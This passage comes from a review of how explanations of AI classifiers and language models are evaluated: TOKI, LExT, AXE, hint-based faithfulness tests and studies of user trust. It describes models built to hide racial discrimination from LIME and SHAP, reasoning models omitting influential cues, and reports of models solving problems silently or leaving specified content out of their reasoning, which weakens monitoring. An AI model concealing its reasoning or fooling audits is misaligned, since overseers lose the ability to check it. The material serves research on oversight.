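R is 0.30 and U is 0.35, so TOKI labels the prediction untrustworthy. If "thanks" had scored 0.10, U would have been 0.25 and TOKI would have labeled it trustworthy. Unlike the overlap rule in the previous section, this calculation accounts for each word's importance, so an irrelevant word with almost no influence on the answer hardly affects the result. Several irrelevant words of moderate importance can still outweigh a relevant one, as "thanks" and "Tuesday" do here.

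A word can be related to a prediction and still be a bad reason for it. Tung and colleagues count opposites, such as "hot" and "cold", as semantically related, and they note that traditional embedding methods treat "expensive" as similar to "cheaper". If a classifier labelled a review negative because of the word "excellent", TOKI might well treat "excellent" as related to "negative" and approve the prediction.

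### TOKI against a rule that always answers "trustworthy"

Tung and colleagues compared TOKI with a baseline that calls a prediction trustworthy if the classifier's confidence is high enough. This is not a demanding comparison, since confidence had already turned out to be a poor proxy. An even simpler baseline is to call every prediction trustworthy. The table gives the accuracy of this rule and of TOKI with LIME:

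| Dataset | Predictions | Always "trustworthy" | TOKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong's data | 358 | 86.9% | 93.0% |
| CAMS | 1,945 | 62.0% | 87.8% |
| HateXplain | 3,306 | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Issues | 2,232 | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Direct labels | 245 | 92.2% | 92.2% |

TOKI is clearly better than the rule on CAMS, slightly better on HateXplain and worse on Issues. On the directly labelled predictions, TOKI and the rule each judge 226 correctly. The rule misses all 19 untrustworthy predictions, while TOKI finds 14 of them but also wrongly flags 14 trustworthy ones.

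Accuracy doesn't show this difference, so Tung and colleagues also report the G-mean:

G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity)

Sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions that the oracle labels trustworthy, and specificity is the share of untrustworthy ones that it labels untrustworthy. The rule that labels every prediction trustworthy has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its G-mean is 0. TOKI's G-mean on the direct labels is √(0.938 × 0.737), or 0.83, compared with 0.31 for confidence. TOKI also scored higher than confidence on Dong's data (0.79 to 0.53), CAMS (0.85 to 0.63) and HateXplain (0.80 to 0.62).

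TOKI's largest gain in plain accuracy over confidence was 46%, on HateXplain. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure that does not match its results.

The G-mean also doesn't take into account how common untrustworthy predictions are, which affects the share of flags that are right. According to the direct labels, half of TOKI's 28 flags were right. If only 2% of predictions were untrustworthy, as in Issues, an oracle with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right about only one flag in five. A developer deciding whether to use TOKI would also need to know how often its flags are likely to be right.

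### How strong is the evidence for TOKI?

The results for TOWER and TOKI are more comparable than they first appear. Removing the undefined cases and two of the eight datasets (the newsgroup posts and DBpedia) from TOWER's 328 human-labelled cases leaves 226 trustworthy and 19 untrustworthy ones. Tung and colleagues' direct labels have the same counts, so the cases are almost certainly the same. On nearly the same material, TOWER found 10 of 21 untrustworthy predictions with 60 false alarms, while TOKI found 14 of 19 with 14 false alarms.

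The keywords seem to explain the improvement. Tung and colleagues ran TOKI without them, comparing each word directly with the class name as TOWER does. On the direct labels, this version recognised only 40% of the trustworthy predictions, compared with 94% for the full version. On HateXplain, it recognised 1.4%.

TOKI's 74% success rate is based on only 19 untrustworthy cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 51% to 88%. Tung and colleagues also chose the distance for separating clusters, 0.3, using results on the same benchmark, so TOKI isn't quite label-free and its scores are probably a little optimistic. The best value varied only between 0.2 and 0.4, which suggests that the effect is small. They tuned the confidence baseline on the benchmark too.

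A more serious problem is that the labels depend on the explanation method. Tung and colleagues tried TOKI with LIME and with two faster methods, one that deletes words in turn and one that calculates how sensitive the output is to each word (its gradient). The reported scores imply that 91% of the HateXplain predictions count as trustworthy with LIME, 87% with deletion and only 25% with gradients. On CAMS the figures are 62%, 53% and 82%. The choice of explanation method can't change the classifier's reasons for an answer, so many of these labels must be wrong about the classifier. It is also hard to support Tung and colleagues' claim that TOKI works best with LIME, because the three versions were scored against different labels.

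LIME is also slow. Judging the 245 predictions took about 98 seconds each on a laptop, and finding the keywords beforehand took 13 days. The deletion method took about 1.5 seconds for each HateXplain prediction, compared with 141 for LIME. Computer time is cheaper than an annotator's, but at this speed TOKI with LIME would be hard to use for monitoring a busy system.

### Attacking the classifier

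The benchmark can only show that TOKI agrees with labels. Tung and colleagues also ran an experiment without trustworthiness labels, using TOKI's word pools to fool classifiers. Their method replaces words in a text one by one until the classifier changes its answer. It swaps words related to the original class for similar keywords that have had little influence on the classifier. It swaps unrelated words for similar ones that have strongly influenced the classifier towards a different class despite having no real connection to it.

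In one example, a review contains the positive words "entertaining" and "unbelievable" and the negative clue "awfully". Replacing only "entertaining" with "humorous" changed the classifier's answer from positive to negative. A2T, an established attack method that chooses synonyms by meaning alone, had to replace both positive words.

TOKI's method matched or beat A2T on the datasets with known results. It fooled the Amazon review classifier on 36% of texts, compared with 19% for A2T, and changed fewer words on average (6.0 versus 7.3). On Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, it succeeded on 50% of texts and A2T on 33%. Their success rates were nearly equal on newsgroup posts (45.8% and 45.6%) and identical on another set of film reviews (99.4%).

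This shows that the word pools contain information about what a classifier responds to, but the attack never uses TOKI's verdicts, so it doesn't show that they are right. A much more direct test would have been to check whether predictions TOKI labels untrustworthy are easier to overturn than those it labels trustworthy. Tung and colleagues did not do this, although they already had most of what they needed.

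TOKI's method may outperform A2T because it uses how strongly each word in the pool has influenced this particular classifier, which A2T doesn't use when choosing a synonym, rather than because it separates keywords from other words. To test this, one could keep the attack's importance scores but assign words to the keyword list at random. If the attack worked just as well, the semantic part of TOKI would have contributed nothing to the advantage.

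The "humorous" example also has little to do with bad reasons. The classifier relied on "entertaining", a good reason to call a review positive. It failed because it gave too little weight to a synonym, which is a robustness problem. As the review of the slow book showed, a prediction can stay the same when the wording changes and still be untrustworthy, so a successful attack on a classifier is at best indirect evidence about its reasons.

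### Explanation quality as a score for a whole system

TOWER and TOKI judge single predictions. *Explanation as Evaluation* (Groth, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a system's overall performance as "the aggregation of the quality of the explanations" it gives. The developer first chooses suitable qualities, such as soundness, coherence or clarity. The system then explains each of its outputs, and people or AI judges score the explanations.

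This approach is attractive because it needs no right answers. Groth and colleagues have in mind tasks such as predicting whether a clinical trial will succeed or a legal appeal will be upheld, where the answer may come years later or experts may disagree. They compare the approach to how reviewers assess a scientific paper by its evidence and methods. The analogy is reasonable, but reviewers can often check the evidence independently, and they know that a well-argued paper can be wrong.

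Groth and colleagues' demonstration used one clinical trial, which compared an experimental drug for Alzheimer-type dementia with a standard one. They had language models write explanations of why the new drug was more effective, some sound but unclear and others clear but unsound. Other models then scored the explanations from 1 to 5. The scores mostly reflected the intended differences. But when the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the time, to judge the unsound explanation as a lay person, its score for soundness rose from 1 to 3 and its score for persuasiveness from 1 to 4.

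The demonstration tested whether AI judges could tell good explanations from bad ones. It could not test whether good explanations go with good performance, because every explanation defended the same conclusion. Testing that would require trials with known outcomes, some predicted correctly and some not, so that the explanation scores for the two groups could be compared. Until someone does this, the link between explanation quality and performance in Groth and colleagues' definition remains an assumption. They also leave it to future work to verify that the approach matches what stakeholders regard as quality.

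There are good reasons to doubt that the relationship is strong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give a wrong answer and still explain its reasoning accurately. It also cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that plausible explanations can mislead AI judges too.

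*LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) is a more cautious version for medical language models. It scores both plausibility and faithfulness, so a model can't do well just by giving convincing explanations. In one example, an explanation about kidney transplants scored 0.87 for plausibility but only 0.47 for faithfulness, for an overall score of 0.61. However, the plausibility part compares the model's explanation with an expert's, so people still have to write the reference explanations.

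It also shows how easily an automatic measure of plausibility can go wrong. Shailya and colleagues first compared explanations by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. A blank explanation scored 0.31, and a passage of gibberish about Kubernetes (a system for managing software) scored 0.88 against an expert's explanation of pain relief for broken ribs. They corrected this by multiplying the similarity by a weight:

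weight = (share of the medical terms in the model's explanation that also appear in the expert's)^0.2

The gibberish contained no medical terms, so its score dropped to 0. But because the exponent is small, the weight penalizes mismatched terms only lightly. If only one in ten of a model's medical terms matched the expert's, the weight would still be 0.63. An explanation that mentioned the right organ and nine wrong drugs could therefore keep most of its score.

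AI judges may be better at this than a formula, but the evidence comes from small studies. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) tested 24 explanations of software failures. AI judges agreed closely with people on whether the explanations identified the cause and helped with a fix, but less on whether they were brief. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), AI judges reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert on 30 documents, and the confidence intervals were too wide to rely on. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Mistral and people rate explanations of a program that identifies irises, and concluded that the models were not ready to replace human judges. Today's models are much stronger and might do better. But an AI judge that agreed perfectly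 with people would still be only as good as they are at recognising plausible explanations.

Asking a model to explain its answers can also change how accurate they are. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 language models a graduate economics exam and found that requesting an explanation raised accuracy from 49% to 56%. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) found the opposite in image classification, where average accuracy fell from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with the most demanding kind. If a company tests its system with explanations on and then turns them off to save money, the system it runs may be noticeably better or worse than the one it tested.

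## Does a plausible explanation show how the model reached its answer?

TOWER and TOKI both depend on LIME listing the words that the classifier really used. But an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. A benchmark that labels predictions by plausibility can go wrong in all four combinations:

| Explanation | What the model did | Label | Possible error |
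|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible and faithful | Used reasons that people accept | Trustworthy | People accept a reason that is in fact bad |
| Plausible but unfaithful | Used other reasons, which stay hidden | Trustworthy | A bad prediction passes |
| Implausible but faithful | Used reasons that people reject | Untrustworthy | People reject a valid reason that they fail to recognise |
| Implausible and unfaithful | Used other reasons, perhaps good ones | Untrustworthy | The prediction fails because of the explanation tool's mistake |

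A plausible but unfaithful explanation is the most dangerous, because it gives nobody a reason to investigate.

People also fail to recognise good reasons. In the 1960s, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace studied whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote the disputed essays in the Federalist Papers. One of the best clues was the word "upon", which Hamilton used far more often than Madison. A classifier would be right to use "upon" to identify Hamilton, but an annotator who saw only that word would probably call it irrelevant. TOKI would probably also rate it as irrelevant, since "upon" is not close in meaning to "Hamilton".

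"Upon" looks no more reasonable as evidence than "back" and "through", the words behind the verdict on the slow book. But Hamilton's habit of using "upon" holds across his writing, while "back" has no real connection to bad books. Finding this out requires testing the pattern on other texts, not just judging how reasonable the word looks.

### When the oracle and the annotators read the same words

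TOKI often uses the same evidence as the people whose labels it has to match. For the 245 direct labels, Tung and colleagues showed annotators LIME's explanation of each prediction, and TOKI then assessed the same predictions using LIME's explanations.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a message "computer" because of the word "file", but LIME wrongly lists "thanks" and "Tuesday" as the reasons. The annotators and TOKI both rate the prediction untrustworthy. Both are wrong, but the benchmark counts this as a success for TOKI. If LIME made such a mistake on 20 of 100 predictions, TOKI could agree with the annotators on all 100 while up to 20 of their labels were wrong.

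Agreement does show that TOKI interprets a list of words roughly as people do. It is no evidence that the list is right.

An unfaithful explanation can also make both the label and TOKI's judgment wrong on CAMS and HateXplain. The people who marked words for these datasets never saw LIME's output, but the label depends on how many words in LIME's explanation they had marked, and TOKI judges the prediction from the same explanation.

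Tung and colleagues list faithfulness among the threats to their study's validity, and they tried two other explanation methods in response. However, changing the method changed both the labels and TOKI's input, so the two still relied on the same explanations.

Avoiding this circularity requires evidence about the classifier that does not come from the explanation being judged. Adding LIME's words to the garage-door review changed the classifier's answer, which is evidence of this kind. Repeating this kind of test on a sample of the 245 predictions would give some idea of how many labels depend on unfaithful explanations.

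### Is plausibility worth pursuing?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not treat an explanation's plausibility as evidence of its faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is unfaithful, meaning it doesn't give the program's real reasons, and the judge believes it, the explanation could affect the defendant's liberty. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

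Plausibility is a poor goal for anyone designing explanations, because a faithful explanation of a bad classifier should look bad. A developer who picks the tool with the most plausible explanations may end up with one that hides the classifier's faults.

Plausibility can still be a useful screen once there is good evidence that the explanations are faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* describes a user who doesn't know the right answer and must decide how much to trust the model's answer. An explanation made up mostly of punctuation and common words gives the user some reason to trust the answer less, but only if the model really used those words.

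Testing faithfulness first would remove most of the errors the tool causes in the bottom half of the table, and most of the hidden reasons. It would not help with "upon", because people would still have to judge whether an unfamiliar reason was good, which might take an expert or a test on new texts.

### Testing explanations when the real reason is known

To test faithfulness, researchers can build a model whose reasons they already know. One common way is to plant a shortcut:

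1. Add an artificial clue to the training data, such as a made-up word in every positive review.
2. Train a classifier on these data.
3. Add the word to new reviews and check that the classifier's answers change.
4. Run the explanation method and see whether it ranks the word near the top.

The third step matters because the classifier may have learned to do without the clue, in which case an explanation that omits the made-up word could be faithful. The test is also biased towards easy cases, because a single strong clue is easier to find than several weak ones that work together. An explanation method could therefore pass and still miss most of the spurious correlations in ordinary data.

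A harder test uses models built to produce innocent-looking explanations. LIME and a similar method, SHAP, work by running the model on altered copies of an input, many of which look unlike any real case. An attacker can therefore build a model that relies on race for realistic inputs and on something harmless for unrealistic ones. LIME and SHAP then base their explanations largely on the harmless behaviour and leave race out. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that both methods consistently gave fair-looking explanations for such discriminatory models. An auditor who judged the explanations by their plausibility would approve the models.

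Some researchers try to guarantee faithfulness through the model's design. In a "select-predict" model, one part selects words from the text, and a second part receives only those words and gives the answer, so its answer must be based on them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* shows why this guarantee is weaker than it sounds.

One problem is that the selector may make the real decision itself. The paper gives an invented film review as an example: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector trained to imitate human rationales could decide that the review is negative because of the word "Iran", then pass "disappointed" to the second part of the model. The second part would answer "negative" based on a plausible word, and the explanation would hide the role of "Iran".

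The selector could also pass on a signal unrelated to the words' meaning, for example by choosing words near the start of the text for one class and near the end for another. To test for this, the researchers tried to guess the models' answers from the positions of the selected words alone. On film reviews, where chance was 50%, they were right about 69% of the time for one design and 54% for another. On news articles in four classes, the figures were 41% and 35%, against 25% by chance.

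These results show that the positions carry information about the answer, so a reader who looks only at the selected words may misunderstand how the model works. They don't prove that the models used the positions, because reviewers may just tend to put praise and complaints in different places.

### How AXE tests explanations without reference explanations

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the right explanation. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called AXE that doesn't require knowing it. AXE applies to tabular data, in which each case is a row of features such as age, income and blood pressure. It is based on the idea that if an explanation picks out the features that matter, those features should be enough to predict the model's output.

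AXE works as follows:

1. Take one case and the n most important features in its explanation.
2. Using only those features, find the k most similar cases in the data.
3. Use the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the original case.
4. Repeat for every case, and report how often the prediction is right.

AXE predicts the model's outputs, whether or not they are correct, so it needs no labels of any kind.

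Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has two features, X₁ and X₂, and outputs 1 whenever X₁ is positive. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For a case at (2, 2), the model outputs 1. If an explanation ranks X₁ first, AXE uses neighbours from the two clusters on the right, which all have output 1, so the score is about 1.0. If an explanation ranks X₂ first, AXE uses neighbours from the two clusters at the top. Half of these have output 1 and half have output 0, so the score is about 0.5.

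They also applied AXE to a diabetes prediction that four methods had each explained differently. With five neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. These scores are coarse because each neighbour counts for 0.2, so the difference between SHAP and integrated gradients is a single patient.

#### Why the usual tests fall short

There are two kinds of alternative to AXE. One compares an explanation with a fixed reference, as the overlap rule does with human rationales. But two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, a follow-up by Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), points out that a fixed reference rewards the same explanation for both. Suppose two classifiers call the same post offensive, one relying on "idiot" and the other on "neighbour". A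 trustworthiness test should find that difference, but if the reference is "idiot", a tool that lists "idiot" for both classifiers will get full marks both times.

The other kind of test changes the features that an explanation ranks highly and measures how much the output changes. LIME works in a similar way, so this test has the same circularity as the classifier benchmark. The test and the explanation method share an assumption and can fail together. Rawal and colleagues found that two such tests, PGI and PGU, gave fairly good scores to random explanations.

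They then tried all three tests on ten models built to discriminate by race or sex while misleading LIME or SHAP. A test passed if it scored explanations that revealed the discrimination above those that hid it. PGI failed on three models and PGU on seven. AXE passed on all ten, scoring the correct explanations 0.96 to 1.00 and the misleading ones 0.68 to 0.77. AXE passed because it uses only real cases, where the models behaved as they would in practice.

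#### Where AXE can go wrong

AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. Suppose the example above had only the clusters at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). X₁ and X₂ would then rise and fall together. The neighbours of a case at (2, 2) would all have output 1 whichever feature AXE used, so an explanation that ranked X₂ first would also score 1.0, even though the model ignores X₂.

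Real features are often correlated in this way. If a lender's model relies on race, and postcode closely tracks race in the data, an explanation based on postcode could score nearly as well as the true one. This is a serious weakness in a test of trustworthiness, because a spurious clue is by definition correlated with the real one. In the experiments on crime data, explanations that put neither race nor the planted decoy first still scored 0.78 to 0.79, slightly above the decoys. The features they put first may have been correlated with race, but such scores could also arise if one output was much more common than the other.

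The ten-out-of-ten result also covers only one kind of attack. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, detecting manipulated explanations is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. AXE has also not been shown to work on text, where thousands of words are possible and most texts contain very few of them.

### Does written reasoning show how a language model got its answer?

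Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes the explanations seem plausible. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that they are not really explanations. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model generates more text in the same way that it generated the answer, without access to a record of the calculations that produced it. Sarkar mentions the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT said they were, but it had made them up.

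This is a good reason to check such explanations before accepting them, but Sarkar goes too far in calling it "theoretically impossible" for them to reflect the process. A model could describe its own behaviour correctly without a record of it, much as an outside observer could. The argument is also weaker when the model writes its reasoning before the answer. The answer then depends partly on the preceding text, so the written reasoning can be part of the process. Researchers can test whether it includes the reasons that mattered.

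#### The hint experiment

The usual test plants a shortcut in the question instead of the training data:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. If the model now answers D, treat the cue as the likely cause.
4. Read the written reasoning and check whether it acknowledges the cue.

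The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the cue. The test needs no trustworthiness labels, and the experimenter knows which cue was added.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues used this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Later studies applied it to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues used six kinds of hint and found lower rates, 39% for DeepSeek R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

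Written reasoning was therefore useful evidence when it mentioned the cue, but it was far from complete, and a cue it left out might well have decided the answer. The gap between 59% and 39% for the same model suggests that the result depends heavily on the kind of cue, so no single percentage can describe a model's faithfulness in general. These models date from early 2025, and current models may have quite different figures.

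*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and that small changes in wording can alter an answer for no obvious reason. Both problems apply to this experiment. Suppose a model switches to D in 20% of cases with the cue, but also in 5% of cases when the experimenter asks again without it. About a quarter of the switches would then have happened anyway, and an explanation that didn't mention the cue would not be unfaithful in those cases. Experimenters need to repeat the question without the cue, and preferably also with an irrelevant remark in its place, to estimate how often the model would switch anyway.

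#### Solving hard problems without visible reasoning

Many test questions are easy enough that a model can answer them without writing anything down. On harder problems, written reasoning used to be stronger evidence because models couldn't reach the answer without it, but this is changing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, has tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI summarises the findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

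The researchers gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out any working. According to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any previously tested model could solve were estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

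AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. (Penalising a model for what it writes may also teach it to leave things out.)

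Together, these abilities make it less safe than it once was to infer that a model used its written reasoning to reach its answer. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, then written reasoning that leads to the right answer probably played a part in reaching it. But if the model can solve the problem silently, the same text might be a faithful account or just a plausible one written alongside. Researchers can check for this by running the model on similar problems with no written reasoning allowed. The more often it succeeds, the less its visible reasoning can establish about how it reached the original answer.

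### LExT: one score for plausibility and faithfulness

The LExT score of Shailya and colleagues combines plausibility P and faithfulness F, each between 0 and 1:

T = (P + F) / 2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F))

The first part is the average of the two scores, and the second is a penalty that grows as they move apart. The formula simplifies to the harmonic mean, 2PF / (P + F). The explanation about kidney transplants therefore got 0.61 rather than 0.67, the ordinary average of its two scores. The total is 0 if either score is 0.

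However, the formula treats P and F as interchangeable. A model with P = 0.9 and F = 0.3 scores 0.45, and so does one with P = 0.3 and F = 0.9. The first gives convincing explanations that don't show how it reached its answers. The second model's explanations do show this, but the reasons look bad or people don't recognise them as good. A hospital should respond to these two models very differently, but it can't tell them apart from the LExT score alone.

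#### What the weights do in practice

P is the average of correctness, which is the explanation's similarity to an expert's, and consistency, which is 1 minus the variance of that similarity when the model answers the same or a reworded question several times. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is always small, so consistency is always high. Shailya and colleagues give an example in which a model's similarity score drops from 0.87 for a coherent explanation to 0.32 for gibberish. If that happened in one of five answers, the variance would be about 0.05, and the model would score about 0.95 for consistency even though few doctors would call it consistent.

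All six models tested had consistency scores of at least 0.96 on both sets of medical questions. Consistency makes up half of the plausibility score, P, so that half was almost the same for every model. Meditron, a medical model, had a correctness score of only 0.28 on one set, but its plausibility score was still 0.64.

The LExT formula appears to give plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F) equal weight, but P varies so little that F largely determines the ranking. On the PubMedQA questions, ranking the models by LExT gives the same order as ranking them by F alone. On QPain, a set of questions about pain management, only two models change places, and their LExT scores differ by 0.0003.

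#### Does F measure faithfulness?

F is supposed to have three components:

- **Question answering:** a larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model judges whether the explanation answers them.
- **Counterfactual stability:** a larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer. The tested model scores well if it then switches its answer.
- **Contextual faithfulness:** the tested model picks five keywords, and the researchers remove them, first all together and then one at a time. It scores well if it then replies that it doesn't know the answer.

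Question answering concerns the content of the explanation and has little to do with how the model reached its answer. Counterfactual stability gives higher scores to models that give in to a false argument, so a model that correctly stood by its answer would get the lowest score. Contextual faithfulness is closer to a real test, but a model that always replied "unknown" would get full marks. Shailya and colleagues acknowledge that Meditron scored 0.59 on QPain partly because it tended to reply this way by default. A capable model might also lose marks for using its medical knowledge to fill in a missing keyword.

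The published scores also don't match the description. In 11 of 12 cases, F equals the average of counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness, and leaves out question answering. Including it would reverse the order of two models on PubMedQA. MMed-Llama3, a medical model, would score about 0.55 and the general-purpose Llama 3 about 0.52, but the published scores are 0.52 and 0.53. This matters because Shailya and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models tend to outperform medical ones.

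A hint experiment would be a better basis for F. A researcher could add an irrelevant remark to each patient's case and, where it changed the model's answer, count how often the explanation mentioned it. Publishing this figure separately alongside P would let a hospital see whether a model's convincing explanations left out what influenced its answers.

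## Do plausible explanations help people and AI judges catch wrong answers?

Even an unfaithful explanation could be useful if it helped people notice wrong answers. A physics student could spot a mistake in the third line of a worked solution and reject the answer, even if the solution doesn't reflect what the model computed. Researchers can test this on questions with known answers. They show some people the AI's answer alone and others the same answer with an explanation, then count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

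### Ratings and guesses compared with real decisions

Many studies use measures that are easier to collect. They ask people how much they trust a system, or have them guess its output from an explanation, which is the task behind Dong's data. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such measures predict how well people do when they make the decision themselves.

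Participants saw photographs of 24 meals. For each one, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its decisions by showing four similar meals and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the help of the AI's recommendations and explanations.

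| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| First experiment: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Second experiment: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Second experiment: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Second experiment: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

When people made real decisions, they trusted the ingredient lists more than the similar meals but caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the lists. A developer who relied on their trust ratings would have picked the explanations that were worse for catching mistakes. The guessing scores did not show this difference either. In the first experiment people did trust the similar meals more, but that preference reversed when they had a real decision to make, so its match with the better explanations was probably luck.

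The difference also barely shows in overall accuracy. Because the AI was right on three meals out of four, overall accuracy works out to about 74% with similar meals and 73% with ingredient lists.

The experiments covered only one topic and used a simulated AI, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both and got the same main results. The results are a reason for caution about the labels from Dong's data, because two kinds of explanation had identical guessing scores but differed by 15 points in how well people caught errors.

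### How often people accept right and wrong answers

Language models make the problem more pressing because they can write a fluent argument for almost any answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people on answers they could not easily check. The questions came from India's very competitive engineering entrance exam, and the participants had finished high school but were not specialists. Each person judged the AI's answers to eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four answered correctly and four wrongly, and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgment.

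The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **No explanation:** only the answer, from DeepSeek R1.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that R1 wrote while working towards its answer.
- **Summary:** a short version of the trace, written by another model.
- **One-sided explanation:** an argument that the answer is correct, which another model wrote afterwards.
- **Two-sided explanation:** arguments that the answer might be correct and that it might be incorrect.

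The paper gives precision p, the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall r, the share of right answers that people accepted. Since half of the answers were right, these two numbers also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

wrong answers accepted = r × (1/p − 1)

For example, suppose there were 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. With no explanation, people accepted 60.9% of the right ones, or 60.9 answers. These made up 53.3% of everything they accepted, so they accepted about 114.3 answers in total, and the other 53.4 were wrong. The same calculation for each condition gives this table:

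| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.9% | 53.4% | 7.5 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.3% | 20.7 |
| Summary | 64.6% | 52.0% | 12.6 |
| One-sided explanation | 75.0% | 58.5% | 16.5 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table doesn't support "not informative". An uninformative explanation should have raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, but one-sided explanations raised it by about 14 points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones, and reasoning traces by about 15 and 2. The paper also reports acceptance rates directly. These differ slightly from the table, and they show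 no increase in acceptance of wrong answers with reasoning traces (54.0%, compared with 54.2% with no explanation).

Palod and colleagues' own measure of "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, shows the same pattern. It was 47.3% with no explanation and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other conditions. Yet the paper's introduction says that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure for no explanation to participants' limited knowledge, but participants in the other groups had the same limits.

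All of the statistical tests compare a condition with two-sided explanations. The conclusion depends on comparing traces or one-sided explanations with no explanation, which none of the tests does. Each rate in the table comes from about 100 judgements. A rough calculation that treats these as independent suggests that the increases for right answers are probably real, while the increases for wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore too small to show that explanations are harmless, but it gives little evidence that they are uninformative.

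More worryingly, when asked after each problem, participants said that 83% of the one-sided explanations had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. But a different model had written the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer. As Jacovi and Goldberg warned, such ratings measure plausibility.

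When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Finding a trace helpful was therefore a poor sign that someone had judged the answer well. This doesn't prove that it caused the mistakes, since some people may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

### Arguments for and against an answer

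To produce two-sided explanations, the researchers asked a model for up to 250 words on why each answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. They compare this to requiring a peer reviewer to list a paper's strengths and weaknesses. The model wasn't told whether the answer was right.

In one example, a reader saw arguments for and against a correct answer to a calculus problem. The argument for it went through the solution. The argument against it could only list mistakes that someone might have made, such as getting a sign wrong, which would have led to a different option. If the answer had been wrong, the argument against it might have pointed to an actual mistake. This could explain how two-sided explanations help, since readers can tell a specific objection from a vague one. Palod and colleagues did not test whether the objections to wrong answers were more specific.

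In this sample, only two-sided explanations clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers, by about 6 points, and they still raised acceptance of right ones. The drop in acceptance of wrong answers was not significant compared with no explanation (p = 0.156), but people were significantly less likely to accept wrong answers with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones (p = 0.017). They were also significantly more accurate with two-sided explanations than with none (p = 0.032). Only two of the twelve tests on people's judgements reached the 5% level, and one false positive among twelve would not be surprising.

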